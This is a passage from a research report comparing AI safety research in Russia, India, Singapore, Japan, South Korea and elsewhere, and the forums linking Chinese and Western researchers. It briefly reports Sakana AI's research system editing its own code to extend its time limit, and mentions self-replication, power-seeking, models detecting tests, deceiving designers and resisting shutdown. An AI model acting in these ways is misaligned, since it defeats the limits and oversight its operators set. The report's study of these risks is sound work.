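The HSE study allows a rougher but more useful estimate. According to Skoltech (2026), a science and technology university in Moscow, the study covers ten top-ranked conferences and uses data from Scopus, a commercial citation database. NeurIPS alone accepted almost 9,800 papers in 2024 and 2025, so Russia's share of papers at all ten conferences over six years is probably below 1%. Under the narrow definition used in the grant-funded project described earlier, safety papers made up about 4% of those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS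 since 2019. At that rate, Russia would have had just over 20 safety papers at the ten conferences in six years.

The real number could well be smaller, because Russian AI research leans towards mathematics. HSE describes its core as optimisation and the mathematics of machine learning. Russia leads the BRICS countries in formal concept analysis, a way of grouping objects by the properties they share. The 560 papers have more than 12,300 citations, or about 22 each, and they score higher than Indian papers on the study's measure of international citation.

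Skoltech accounts for about 20% of Russia's contribution, more than any other Russian university. Skoltech itself reports more than 300 papers at top-ranked conferences, which would be over half of Russia's 560. Its count runs into 2026 and may include other conferences. HSE may also have divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which would lower Skoltech's share.

Sanctions make these totals harder to interpret. Skoltech has been on the US Treasury's SDN list since August 2022, and conferences subject to US law usually reject papers from listed institutions. A six-year total doesn't show how many of Skoltech's papers appeared before the listing. If conferences now apply the rule more strictly, Russia's count could fall even if its researchers do just as much work.

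### Fewer Western co-authors, but not more Chinese ones

Russian scientists lost many Western co-authors after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In 2021, 10.1% of Russian research in all fields had an American co-author and 10% had a German one, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*. By 2023 these shares had fallen to 6.7% and 5.4%. An analyst told Times Higher Education that two-thirds of Russian research had no foreign co-authors.

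China became Russia's largest research partner in 2023, mainly because Russia's collaboration with other partners had shrunk. The news service Science|Business counted 3,538 joint Russian–Chinese papers in 2022 and 3,280 in 2023, and expected late data to add a few hundred to the 2023 count. Links with India, which had been growing for two decades, also seem to have stalled.

Gallo and colleagues place Russia among the countries moving closer to China in AI research up to 2021. Their null model predicts fewer joint papers for a pair of countries when either one's total foreign collaboration falls. If Russia loses Western partners but writes the same number of papers with China, its score with China will therefore rise. An update to 2026 might show the two countries converging faster for this reason alone.

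European sanctions don't forbid individuals from writing papers together, but the European Union removed Russian partners from its Horizon Europe research programme, and the lack of direct flights makes visits slow and expensive. Russian science is also short of money, so politics may not explain the whole decline. Some scientists also avoid foreigners because they fear being convicted of passing on secrets. Such convictions seem to have become more common since the invasion, according to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites*, and a Russian science journalist told the outlet that some of those convicted had only done ordinary things such as presenting a paper.

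*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found much less disruption. It estimates that nine EU countries' rates of collaboration with Russia stayed largely stable from 2021 to 2024. In papers with authors from several countries, the rate fell from 16.9% to 14.8% in physics and astronomy and rose slightly in medicine. The estimates vary widely between countries, and an average can hide a steep fall in a single country such as Germany. Papers also take months or years to appear, so some published in 2023 and 2024 came from projects that began before the war.

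Evidence on AI research since 2022 is patchy, but it shows that some Western ties survive. In 2025, researchers at the technology company Yandex wrote papers with colleagues at ETH Zurich, the American company Red Hat and a university in Abu Dhabi, according to Yandex Research. By contrast, the 11 joint research projects that HSE chose for official funding in 2026, covering science generally, have foreign partners from Brazil, South Africa, China, India and Oman, according to Ведомости's *В НИУ ВШЭ стартуют 11 исследовательских проектов с участием научных центров* (2026). The same newspaper's *Как российская наука меняет географию публикаций в международных журналах* (2026) describes a clear shift in publishing towards the East and the global South, though Russians still publish in the West.

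### How many researchers left

Estimates of emigration differ depending on who is counted. By August 2023, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), an independent Russian outlet, had identified at least 270 academics who had left leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg since the invasion of Ukraine. It compared old and new staff lists and excluded anyone who had moved abroad but kept a Russian post. Of the 270, 160 had left HSE and 32 had left Skoltech. Both have AI centres, so AI research may have suffered more than most subjects.

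A later count used ORCID, a registry in which researchers keep their own career records. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that at least 2,500 scholars had cut their ties with Russia by early 2024. About 1,600 had listed a foreign employer, and another 900 had ended or deleted their Russian affiliation and given another country as their home. The count is a minimum because only 20% to 30% of researchers at some major universities had a profile, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024), and people often wait six to twelve months before updating one.

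The Moscow Times also reports that 30% of scholars registered with ORCID left Russia in 2022. That can't be right, because ORCID listed over 130,000 scientists at Russian institutions, and 30% of them would be over 39,000 people. The percentage probably refers only to those who changed jobs.

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) gives the highest figure, more than 5,500 scholars who left Russia and published abroad in 2023. Ding tracked authors through OpenAlex and counted a departure only when an author's papers stopped listing any Russian institution. Ding also estimates that departures accelerated after 2022, but the model has only two years of data from that period, so the acceleration is less well established than the jump in departures.

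Ding reports a much larger fall in the number of scholars publishing from inside Russia, of more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. If the other figures are even roughly right, most of these people cannot have emigrated. Some had probably stopped publishing, and others may have published in venues that OpenAlex had not yet covered. Russia's share of the world's papers had also begun to fall before the war, in 2019, according to LSE (2024).

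The United States, China, Germany and Britain took in the most departing scholars from 2000 to 2023, according to Ding's data. Chemistry World's *Estimates suggest at least 2500 scientists have left Russia* names Central Asia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as newer destinations. National averages understate the losses in a few departments. About half the professors in St Petersburg State University's mathematics and computer science faculty left Russia in the first year of the war, according to T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war*.

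### What "trusted" AI means

Russian officials and engineers usually discuss AI safety under the name "trusted AI". The national AI strategy, which President Putin amended in February 2024, uses the term for technologies that meet security standards, respect principles such as non-discrimination, and cannot harm people or the interests of society and the state.

The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, runs a research centre for trusted AI. The institute's director, Arutyun Avetisyan, wrote in a footnote to a 2025 talk on creating trusted systems that trustedness in this context equals *bezopasnost*. Like the Chinese *anquan*, *bezopasnost* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Russian work on AI mostly concerns security.

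A 2024 HSE University briefing on making AI safer begins with cybercrime and leaks of personal data. The university's *Ethics and Trusted AI* page describes safe AI as protecting personal data, preventing errors and minimising risks. Alignment could fit under the last two, but the page doesn't mention a model that pursues the wrong goal.

In *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (2025), Alexander Shoitov of the digital ministry described the progress of the state-backed consortium for research on AI security. One member, Gazinformservice, had listed 61 threats to software that uses machine learning, with 141 available remedies. The consortium was preparing another list for critical infrastructure and government information systems, using material from the Academy of Cryptography, and was starting to test it with three regions. The state-controlled bank Sber had produced its own model of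 cyber threats to AI, which covers every stage from data collection onwards.

A working group on secure AI development also draws many of its members from cybersecurity. Its chair, Vartan Padaryan of the Ivannikov Institute, listed 23 member organisations in a May 2025 presentation. Nine are cybersecurity companies, and the others include the digital ministry, the Academy of Cryptography, the bank VTB and several universities. The group's members know how to stop an attacker from corrupting training data or stealing a model. These skills are useful in safety research because corrupted data can plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They are less useful against a model that has learned to deceive its users without an attacker's help.

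Padaryan and two colleagues have since presented a draft national standard for developing AI software securely. In *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (2026), they argue that legal requirements should match what technology can already do, and that people are ignoring proposals that lack clear criteria or ways of checking them. This is sensible advice for ordinary software, but applying it strictly would leave loss of human control out of the rules, because nobody has a reliable test for it.

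Russian specialists follow the foreign debate. Padaryan's slides from February 2025 present trusted AI as a worldwide trend, and their list of milestones includes the American government's AI risk framework and the Center for AI Safety, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. The center's place on that list is weak evidence that anyone in Moscow has taken up its research.

### Interpretability in Moscow

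A few Russian teams publish work that would count as safety research almost anywhere. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Galichin and colleagues at Skoltech and AIRI, a Moscow institute with close ties to Sber, studied a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally represent one idea. They then looked for features that became active around words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which a model tends to write when it expresses uncertainty or checks its work.

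Strengthening some of these features made the model reason at greater length and score somewhat better on hard problems. This suggests that the features help cause the behaviour rather than just accompany it. DeepSeek had built the model on Meta's Llama, and Anthropic did much to popularise the method, so the Moscow team drew on both Chinese and American work.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev and colleagues at T-Bank's technology arm traced features across the layers through which a language model processes text. A sparse autoencoder usually describes only one layer, so they matched similar features in neighbouring layers to follow a feature from where it first appears. By strengthening or suppressing the matched features, they could steer the model's writing towards or away from a theme, though suppressing a dangerous ability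 would be much harder.

Yandex had 15 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025. It lists its main subjects as efficient language models, optimisation, learning from tables and graphs, and image generation, none of which is mainly about safety. It may now have less computing power for experiments, because Ukrainian drones have struck its data centres and experts consulted by T-invariant think the damage extends to its three supercomputers.

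### Outside the main safety bodies

Russia is missing from most international bodies that deal with frontier AI safety. It did not take part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, although China did. The international network of AI safety institutes started in November 2024 without Russia or China. About 30 governments, including those of China and Ukraine, nominated experts to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, but Russia's did not.

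Russia takes part in United Nations talks on AI, as any member state can, and Russian organisations have built their own network. The AI Alliance Network has 28 member organisations from 21 countries, and its 11 newest members come from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future*. More than 270 researchers from 36 countries contributed to the network's report on the future of AI. The article is promotional. The network deals with AI in general, so it does not replace a body that tests models. A Russian researcher who finds a serious flaw in a foreign model has few official channels for reporting it.

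### Little work, or poor records?

Databases certainly miss some Russian safety research. ETO counts only English-language papers, and much of the work on trusted AI is in Russian, including a 2022 overview by twenty researchers, several of them from the Ivannikov Institute. Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS, Russia* lists 293 authors and 548 publications for the institute's centre, but these may not all be safety papers, since a mathematician's page can include work on any subject. Paper counts also leave out draft standards, threat lists and secret work for the armed forces. In *US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Vladimirov and Sheresheva attribute Russia's low position in AI research partly to limits on publishing abroad.

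These gaps explain the shortage of security papers better than the shortage of alignment papers. The leading conferences publish in English regardless of authors' nationality, and Russians published only 560 papers there on all of AI. Preprint servers are open to researchers whom a conference might turn away. A Russian group with a strong alignment result would have good reason to write in English, because most of its likely readers are abroad. Most plausibly, Russia does a fair amount of work on AI security that foreign databases miss, some good interpretability research that they include, and little work on keeping control of very capable models.

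Emigration also makes the record look sparse, because a researcher who leaves Skoltech for Abu Dhabi no longer adds to Russia's count. The count therefore understates what people trained in Russia contribute to the field, which only a search by author could correct. But leaving out emigrants is correct when measuring Russia's own safety capacity, because they are no longer in Russia to test Sber's models.

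## Safety research in India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere

India ranks fifth in the world for safety papers and Japan tenth, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Singapore and South Korea publish fewer, but both are among the ten countries with the most highly cited safety papers. ETO's public tables give no safety totals for the Gulf states, Latin America or Africa.

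Papers in the most-cited tenth allow a comparison that includes some of these smaller producers.

| Country | Most-cited AI papers, 2019–2024 | Most-cited safety papers, 2019–2024 | Safety papers per 100 AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,026 | 1,643 | 3.8 |
| Singapore | under 5,198 | 165 | over 3.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5,198 | under 100 | under 2 |
| China | 59,577 | 916 | 1.5 |
| South Korea | 6,908 | 99 | 1.4 |
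| India | 11,448 | 100 | 0.9 |

The world figure is about 3.1. Only the United States and Singapore are above it, and India is furthest below.

### What lies behind India's growth

India's AI safety output grew nearly sixteenfold (1,481%) from 2019 to 2024, while Indian AI research as a whole tripled, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). If both grew at steady rates, safety papers rose from about 0.4% of Indian AI papers to 2%. Most of the increase therefore came from Indian researchers moving into topics that ETO counts as safety.

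ETO doesn't break the Indian total down by topic, but explainable AI may well make up much of it. This research tries to show why a model reached a decision, such as which part of an X-ray led it to diagnose pneumonia. ETO's definition of safety includes it, and the timing fits. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) found very few papers before 2018, a steep rise after 2020 and a peak in 2023 and 2024. The field is also easy to enter, because a team that already classifies X-rays can run a standard explanation method on its model and add a section to the paper.

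The same study found that the United States, Britain and Germany contributed most to the subject, which seems to count against this explanation. But its 1,521 papers average 123 citations each, so the sample favours well-known work and would miss much of what Indian researchers publish.

ETO's classifier may also have inflated the Indian total by mislabelling papers, though probably by less than the earlier estimate of 1,600 false positives suggests. At the error rate behind that estimate, it would have mislabelled more than 130 Indian papers in 2019, about twice India's estimated safety total for that year. The errors probably cluster in certain topics, perhaps including some that later became popular in India.

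There is only indirect evidence of where Indian safety research is published. *Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026) lists five leading producers of AI research from 2023 to 2025: SRM Institute of Science and Technology, Saveetha, Chitkara, Vellore Institute of Technology and Koneru Lakshmaiah. All five are private universities rather than Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's elite public engineering schools. India's national university ranking rewards publications, which gives private universities a reason to produce many papers quickly. Much of the new safety work may therefore appear at regional conferences and in less selective journals, but ETO's tables are not enough to confirm this.

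Low citation counts are common across Indian AI research. Indian safety papers average 13 citations, compared with 11.4 for all Indian AI papers. The gap is much larger worldwide. In its previous edition, the Emerging Technology Observatory found an average of 28 citations for safety papers and 16 for all AI papers. Most Indian safety papers are recent, but that can't fully explain their low citation counts, because only about 4% are in the most-cited tenth for their year, compared with 6% of all Indian AI papers. One would expect this if many Indian researchers apply existing safety methods to local problems and few develop methods that others reuse.

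India has long had close research ties with the United States. CSET's *Mapping India's AI Potential* found that Indian AI researchers wrote papers with American researchers five times as often as with those of any other country. Those ties have since weakened, and Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a third centre of AI research.

### India's safety institute

In January 2025 India's IT minister announced an AI safety institute. It would have a small hub, with universities, companies and other partners doing the research, according to *India Takes the Lead* (2025) from IndiaAI, the government's national AI programme. The institute's research was planned to cover subjects including auditing tools, bias and unlearning, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* (July 2025).

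Sources differ on whether India's AI safety institute exists yet. IndiaAI describes it as established. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) referred to continuing efforts to establish it, and on 1 October the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) called for one as though India had none. A week later, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, spoke of what would happen after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Most likely, the government has a research funding programme under the institute's name but has not yet set up the institute itself.

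That programme has 13 projects. IndiaAI chose eight in a first round, on subjects such as privacy and explainability, and five in a second. The second round drew more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so about one in eighty succeeded. Many of the others may have been weak, since an expression of interest takes little effort to write. But even if nine in ten were unusable, India funded only five of about 40 usable proposals.

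Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. This is too strong if bias counts as a safety problem, because Indian researchers have published tests for caste and religious stereotypes in language models. India mostly uses models from abroad, but such tests still matter there because a developer in California is unlikely to think of most of the problems specific to India. The testing specialist Srinivas Padmanabhuni argues in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that foreign models need checking for Indian languages, regional accents, caste and religion.

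### Singapore's highly cited papers

Singapore's 165 most-cited safety papers average 226.7 citations each, compared with 235.3 for the American papers in this group and 171.8 for the Chinese ones. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) accounts for 75 of Singapore's papers, which average 204.5 citations. The other 90 average about 245, so Singapore's high average does not come from NTU alone.

NTU also does not seem to specialise in safety, since its share of the world's most-cited safety papers (about 1.3%) is close to its share of the most-cited AI papers (1.2%). ETO gives each institution full credit for a co-authored paper, so foreign partners may account for some of NTU's citations.

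In 2024 Singapore's government chose NTU's Digital Trust Centre as the country's AI safety institute. The institute is therefore part of a university that already had the researchers, whereas India is trying to build a new hub and find partners for it. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate and much smaller organisation, supports a local community of safety researchers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists twelve people from four Singaporean universities and four contributors from the hub, which gives some idea of the local field's size. Singapore organised the meeting that led to the document, so its researchers were probably easier to invite than researchers from other countries.

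### Does Singapore link Chinese and Western researchers?

Co-authorship data provide little evidence that Singapore connects the Chinese and American research communities, though people often describe it as a bridge between them. Singapore has good relations with both countries, and many of its scientists speak English and Chinese.

Gallo and colleagues found that Singapore was among the countries moving towards China and away from the United States, while Canada, Japan, France and three others moved closer to both. These trends cover all AI research, not just safety research, and don't measure how strong each tie is.

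Research on AI bias is closer to safety. *Whose fairness?* found that the Chinese bias researchers in its sample worked mainly with partners in the United States (13 joint papers) and Britain (5), followed by Hong Kong and Italy (3 each). Singapore is not among the main partners listed. The numbers are tiny, but like the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS 2025, they suggest that Chinese and American researchers who want to write together mostly do so directly.

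A proper test would count how many of the co-author chains connecting American and Chinese safety researchers pass through someone in Singapore. Removing the Singaporean authors from the network would then show how many American-Chinese pairs lose their connection, much as Roytburg and Miller removed the most prolific authors from theirs. Papers with authors in all three countries would need separate treatment, because their American and Chinese authors are already directly connected.

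The case for Singapore as a meeting place is much stronger. The steering committee for the 2026 document had five members from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. Few other governments could have assembled that group. A meeting can lead to joint work, but it can also produce a shared list of priorities that participants then pursue separately in their own countries.

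### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States, and their scientists have close ties with American universities and companies. Because these scientists belong to Western research networks, even though they work outside the leading Western laboratories, their safety papers provide little evidence about how ideas reach a country that is cut off from the West.

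Japanese safety research is small but growing faster than Japanese AI research as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, safety papers increased by 130% and AI papers by 14%, which roughly doubled safety's share of AI papers. Japanese safety papers average 26.9 citations, nearly twice the average for Japanese AI papers.

South Korea published fewer safety papers than Japan, which published 931, but 99 of South Korea's are in the most-cited tenth. That is more than 10% of its safety papers. Japan's share is no higher, because it has at most 99 such papers. However, South Korea publishes fewer than two safety papers for every 100 on AI, compared with about three worldwide.

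Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and South Korea opened one that November. Japan's institute soon published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Companies may find such guides more useful than many research papers, but a database of scholarly articles probably won't include them.

One of the best-known safety observations from Japan came from a project that was not mainly about safety. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI built a system to do machine-learning research by itself. When some experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The result is hard to call purely Japanese, because former Google researchers helped found the company and academics in Britain and Canada worked on the project.

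In South Korea, researchers at the university KAIST and the internet company Naver adapted an English-language test for social bias. Because some American stereotypes mean nothing to Koreans, the team changed the groups in certain questions, dropped other questions and wrote new ones. Naver is also the South Korean company on METR's list of published frontier safety policies.

Both countries have moved closer to China in AI research despite their alliance with the United States. Gallo and colleagues found that Japan's ties with China strengthened faster than its ties with the United States.

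### The Gulf states, Latin America and Africa

Saudi Arabia ranks tenth in the world for highly cited AI papers, ahead of Japan and France, but it doesn't make the top ten for safety. Even if it only just missed that list, fewer than two in 100 of its highly cited AI papers would be about safety. The kingdom has evidently put most of its AI money and talent into other subjects.

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has published a safety framework and is on METR's list. It is another organisation with strong American connections, since Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

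ETO's tables give only upper limits for Latin America and Africa. No country in either region published more than 931 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, or more than 99 highly cited ones, and the real figures are probably far lower. Gallo and colleagues found that South American countries form a tight collaboration cluster, so a study of ties with the United States and China may miss some of Brazilian researchers' close partners.

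Governments in these regions take part in international assessments. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each nominated an expert to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*. Advisers comment on drafts, but a separate group wrote the text. Kenya was also a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. By contrast, Casper and Mindermann list more than 100 contributors, none of them from a Latin American institution.

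Small research communities have formed with little government help. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, for example, trains Africans for careers in AI safety. In February 2026 Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Aneja argued that AI systems are spreading quickly through important services in countries whose institutions have little capacity to check them. The network is too new to judge by its publications.

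### Who writes the research on AI bias

*Whose fairness?* covers the authorship of AI bias research in all these countries, but no comparable study does this for safety research. Its team, most of them at a research centre in Nepal, searched several databases and selected 692 papers, nearly all from 2015 or later. They recorded where every author worked, and separately where the first author worked.

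The first author was at an American institution for 48.7% of the papers. India had 25 papers in total, compared with 389 for the United States, but more than any other country in South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The researchers measure this imbalance with a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every country wrote the same number of papers and 1 if a single country wrote them all. They get 0.78 for the 52 countries that contributed. Including the roughly 140 countries with no papers would raise it to about 0.94. Some of the inequality reflects differences in population and wealth, such as those between Rwanda and the United States.

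Authorship is most concentrated in the research that others build on. The largest group, 319 papers, develops general definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias, which specialists in medicine or language models use. Americans were first authors on 58% of these papers. Chinese researchers were first authors on only 1.3%, compared with 17% of the papers on bias in language models.

If the standard tests check for racial bias as Americans understand it, a hospital in Chennai could buy a system that passes them all and still treats patients differently by caste. The study doesn't demonstrate such failures, but it cites its authors' earlier work in Nepal, which found biases that foreign tests did not fully capture.

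Some of the imbalance arises because the databases favour work in English, so a Brazilian paper in Portuguese would probably be missing. The researchers doubt that better coverage would reverse the overall pattern, and they are very likely right, given the gap between 389 papers and 25.

### Computing power, money, access and people

India has quickly expanded its shared computing power. The government announced more than 18,000 graphics processors in January 2025, and Storyboard18 reported a total of over 34,000 by July. Safety researchers have to share them with start-ups that are training models, but most safety experiments need far less computing power than training does. A lack of grants may now limit Indian universities more than a lack of processors, given that five of the 400 proposals succeeded.

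Private investment in AI is about fifty times as large in the US as in India, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026). These totals cover all kinds of AI, and little of the money would go to safety in either country. The gap still affects safety research, because the companies that build large models are the ones that hire safety teams and have unreleased models for them to study.

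Researchers in India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea can pay to use the main American models, unlike those in China, but the most restricted models are harder to get. In July 2026 India was negotiating with the American government for access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing so that it could test the security of its critical digital systems, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India therefore depends on a foreign company and a foreign government for a tool it considers necessary to its defence.

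India trains many AI researchers who then work in the United States, which probably helps explain why Indians write so often with American colleagues. Singapore benefits from migration by recruiting scientists from abroad. A small African group is more vulnerable to emigration than either country because it may have only two or three experienced researchers. If one of them accepts a job in London, the group loses a supervisor as well as an author, and the students who would have written its next papers may leave too.

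## Scientific meetings, safety institutes and government talks

Chinese and Western safety researchers also meet at small scientific gatherings, write joint reports and take part in talks between their governments. Participants could use these channels to share what papers leave out, such as failed methods or near misses. So far, these channels have mostly produced agreement on which problems matter. The clearest exchange of test methods has been among government safety institutes, in a network founded without China.

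It is hard to show that a technique or test result passed through a particular channel, because someone would have to identify it and show that the other side learned of it there and not from a published paper. Most of the meetings are private, so participants may have shared more than outsiders can tell.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 four senior computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, brought Chinese and Western colleagues together for an International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The group met again in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Most participants are professors, and they end each meeting by signing a statement in their own names.

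The March 2024 Beijing statement lists five "red lines". AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by themselves. They also should not be able to mislead their designers about whether they could do these things.

Nine months later, Fudan researchers used the words "red line" in the title of their paper on self-replication tests. The dialogues may have helped the term spread in China, although researchers elsewhere had worried about self-replicating AI for years. At most, the Fudan team adopted a research priority from abroad, since it ran its own experiment.

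The 2025 meeting may have helped a safety technique spread to China. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meeting, whose statement called for investment in AI that is safe by design. Two months later, the laboratory's *R²AI* paper cited *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Bengio and Russell. But researchers at the laboratory could have learned of the idea without the meeting, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had been public for more than a year.

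### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* so that they would have a shared account of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, so the Chinese government's nominee can criticise the text but cannot veto it.

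The list of nominating governments for the 2026 edition includes China but not Russia or the United States. The US government had nominated someone for the first edition, and many American scientists still worked on the 2026 text.

The report summarises existing evidence, so new techniques are unlikely to spread through it. Its main value is that people in different countries can argue from the same facts. For example, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, cited it in an essay before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The essay used the report to show that AI is advancing rapidly and that managing the risks is a global problem. Diplomats probably read such essays more often than technical papers.

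Chinese companies have been less involved in the report. Eighteen companies and other industry organisations reviewed the 2026 draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None was Chinese, although five of the report's twelve example language systems are. Mistakes about Chinese safeguards were therefore more likely to go uncorrected, and Chinese companies missed a chance to point the writers to unpublicised results.

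### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government held its first meeting on AI safety research in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each led to a document called the Singapore Consensus, which sets out the research that participants consider most urgent. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of the 2026 edition, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

The first edition divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The second adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention is not enough. It also gives more attention to three problems that Chinese and American developers share: open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, models can recognise when they are being tested, and developers increasingly use AI to supervise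 other AI.

A companion report on AI agents is closer to an exchange of methods. It sets out ten principles, drawing on information from leading developers about how they manage agents and on official frameworks from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. One principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that books meetings should not be able to read the company's payroll. Another is that people should be able to interrupt an agent while it works.

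Contributors to the Consensus include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open Chinese models, are not represented. Chinese and American companies could plausibly have learned something useful about each other's practices in Singapore. But a company that follows the principle of least privilege could have learned it elsewhere, since the idea has been known in computer security for decades.

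Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data shows how hard it is to trace influence. The Consensus, published in July 2026, describes filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. Moonshot released a model made in roughly this way in October. The timing is consistent with the Consensus having influenced Moonshot, but researchers had discussed data filtering publicly for years, and the company attributes its decision to what it noticed during training.

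Agreement on priorities may also matter less than it seems. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Those developers needed stronger reasons to use the methods, and a list of research topics does not provide such reasons.

### Who is in the room

Both 2026 documents list their contributors and the contributors' institutions, so the lists can serve as a small dataset on who takes part. The table groups people by the country of their institution, counting Google DeepMind as British and the Future of Life Institute as American. Some small organisations are hard to place, so several of the figures could be off by two or three.

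| Country of institution | Safety Report: writers | Safety Report: senior advisers | Consensus: steering committee | Consensus: other contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, international or unclear | 8 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
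| Total | 33 | 24 | 14 | 94 |

The table leaves out Bengio's role as chair of the Safety Report, the government nominees and the staff who organised the work on either document.

People at Chinese institutions make up 5% of the Safety Report's writers and senior advisers, and 18% of the Consensus's steering committee and other contributors. China accounts for 12% of the safety papers in ETO's count, so it is underrepresented in the Safety Report and somewhat overrepresented in the Consensus. The host countries are the best represented in both. British institutions supplied 26% of the Safety Report's writers and senior advisers, compared with about 4% of safety papers, and the British government's AI Security Institute provides much of the report's secretariat.

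The same few people connect the projects. All three people from Chinese institutions in the Safety Report columns, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, also worked on the Consensus. Yao and Zhang also helped start the International Dialogues. This overlap makes the projects easier to organise, since the participants already know and presumably trust one another, but it also makes the projects depend on people who would be hard to replace. Yao, for example, was born in 1946, and a successor would need both a scientific reputation and good connections in Beijing.

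The contributors to the Consensus include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office, India's IT ministry and the Chinese state research institute CAICT, but nobody from an American government body. The Safety Report also lacks an American nominee. These absences suggest that the scientific channels link Chinese institutions to American universities, non-profits and companies much better than to the American government.

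### Shanghai, and talks between private experts

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, combines a trade fair with speeches and many side events. President Xi attended in 2026, and Concordia AI planned a forum there on frontier and agent safety. Chinese companies have announced safety commitments at the conference, and foreign researchers use it to meet people who rarely travel.

At a meeting during his visit that month, Labenz learned of the Chinese technique for confining dangerous abilities to removable parts of a model. This is one of the few documented cases of a foreigner learning of an unpublished technique at a meeting. Labenz told listeners of The Cognitive Revolution about it, so at least the method's existence became known outside China, though a short description is not enough to reproduce an experiment.

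In diplomacy, Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. One long-running Track 2 series brings together Chinese and American specialists on AI and international security. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025), by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes a round in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 people took part, and the speakers included Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the American defence department.

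The experts in Dubai used specific scenarios to sort AI risks into levels and compared what each side means by "loss of control", which is useful preparation for officials. An American might use the phrase for an AI agent that resists shutdown, while a Chinese official might first think of a system taken over by a foreign hacker. If the two governments later sign an agreement to report any loss of control, which incidents they report could depend on that difference.

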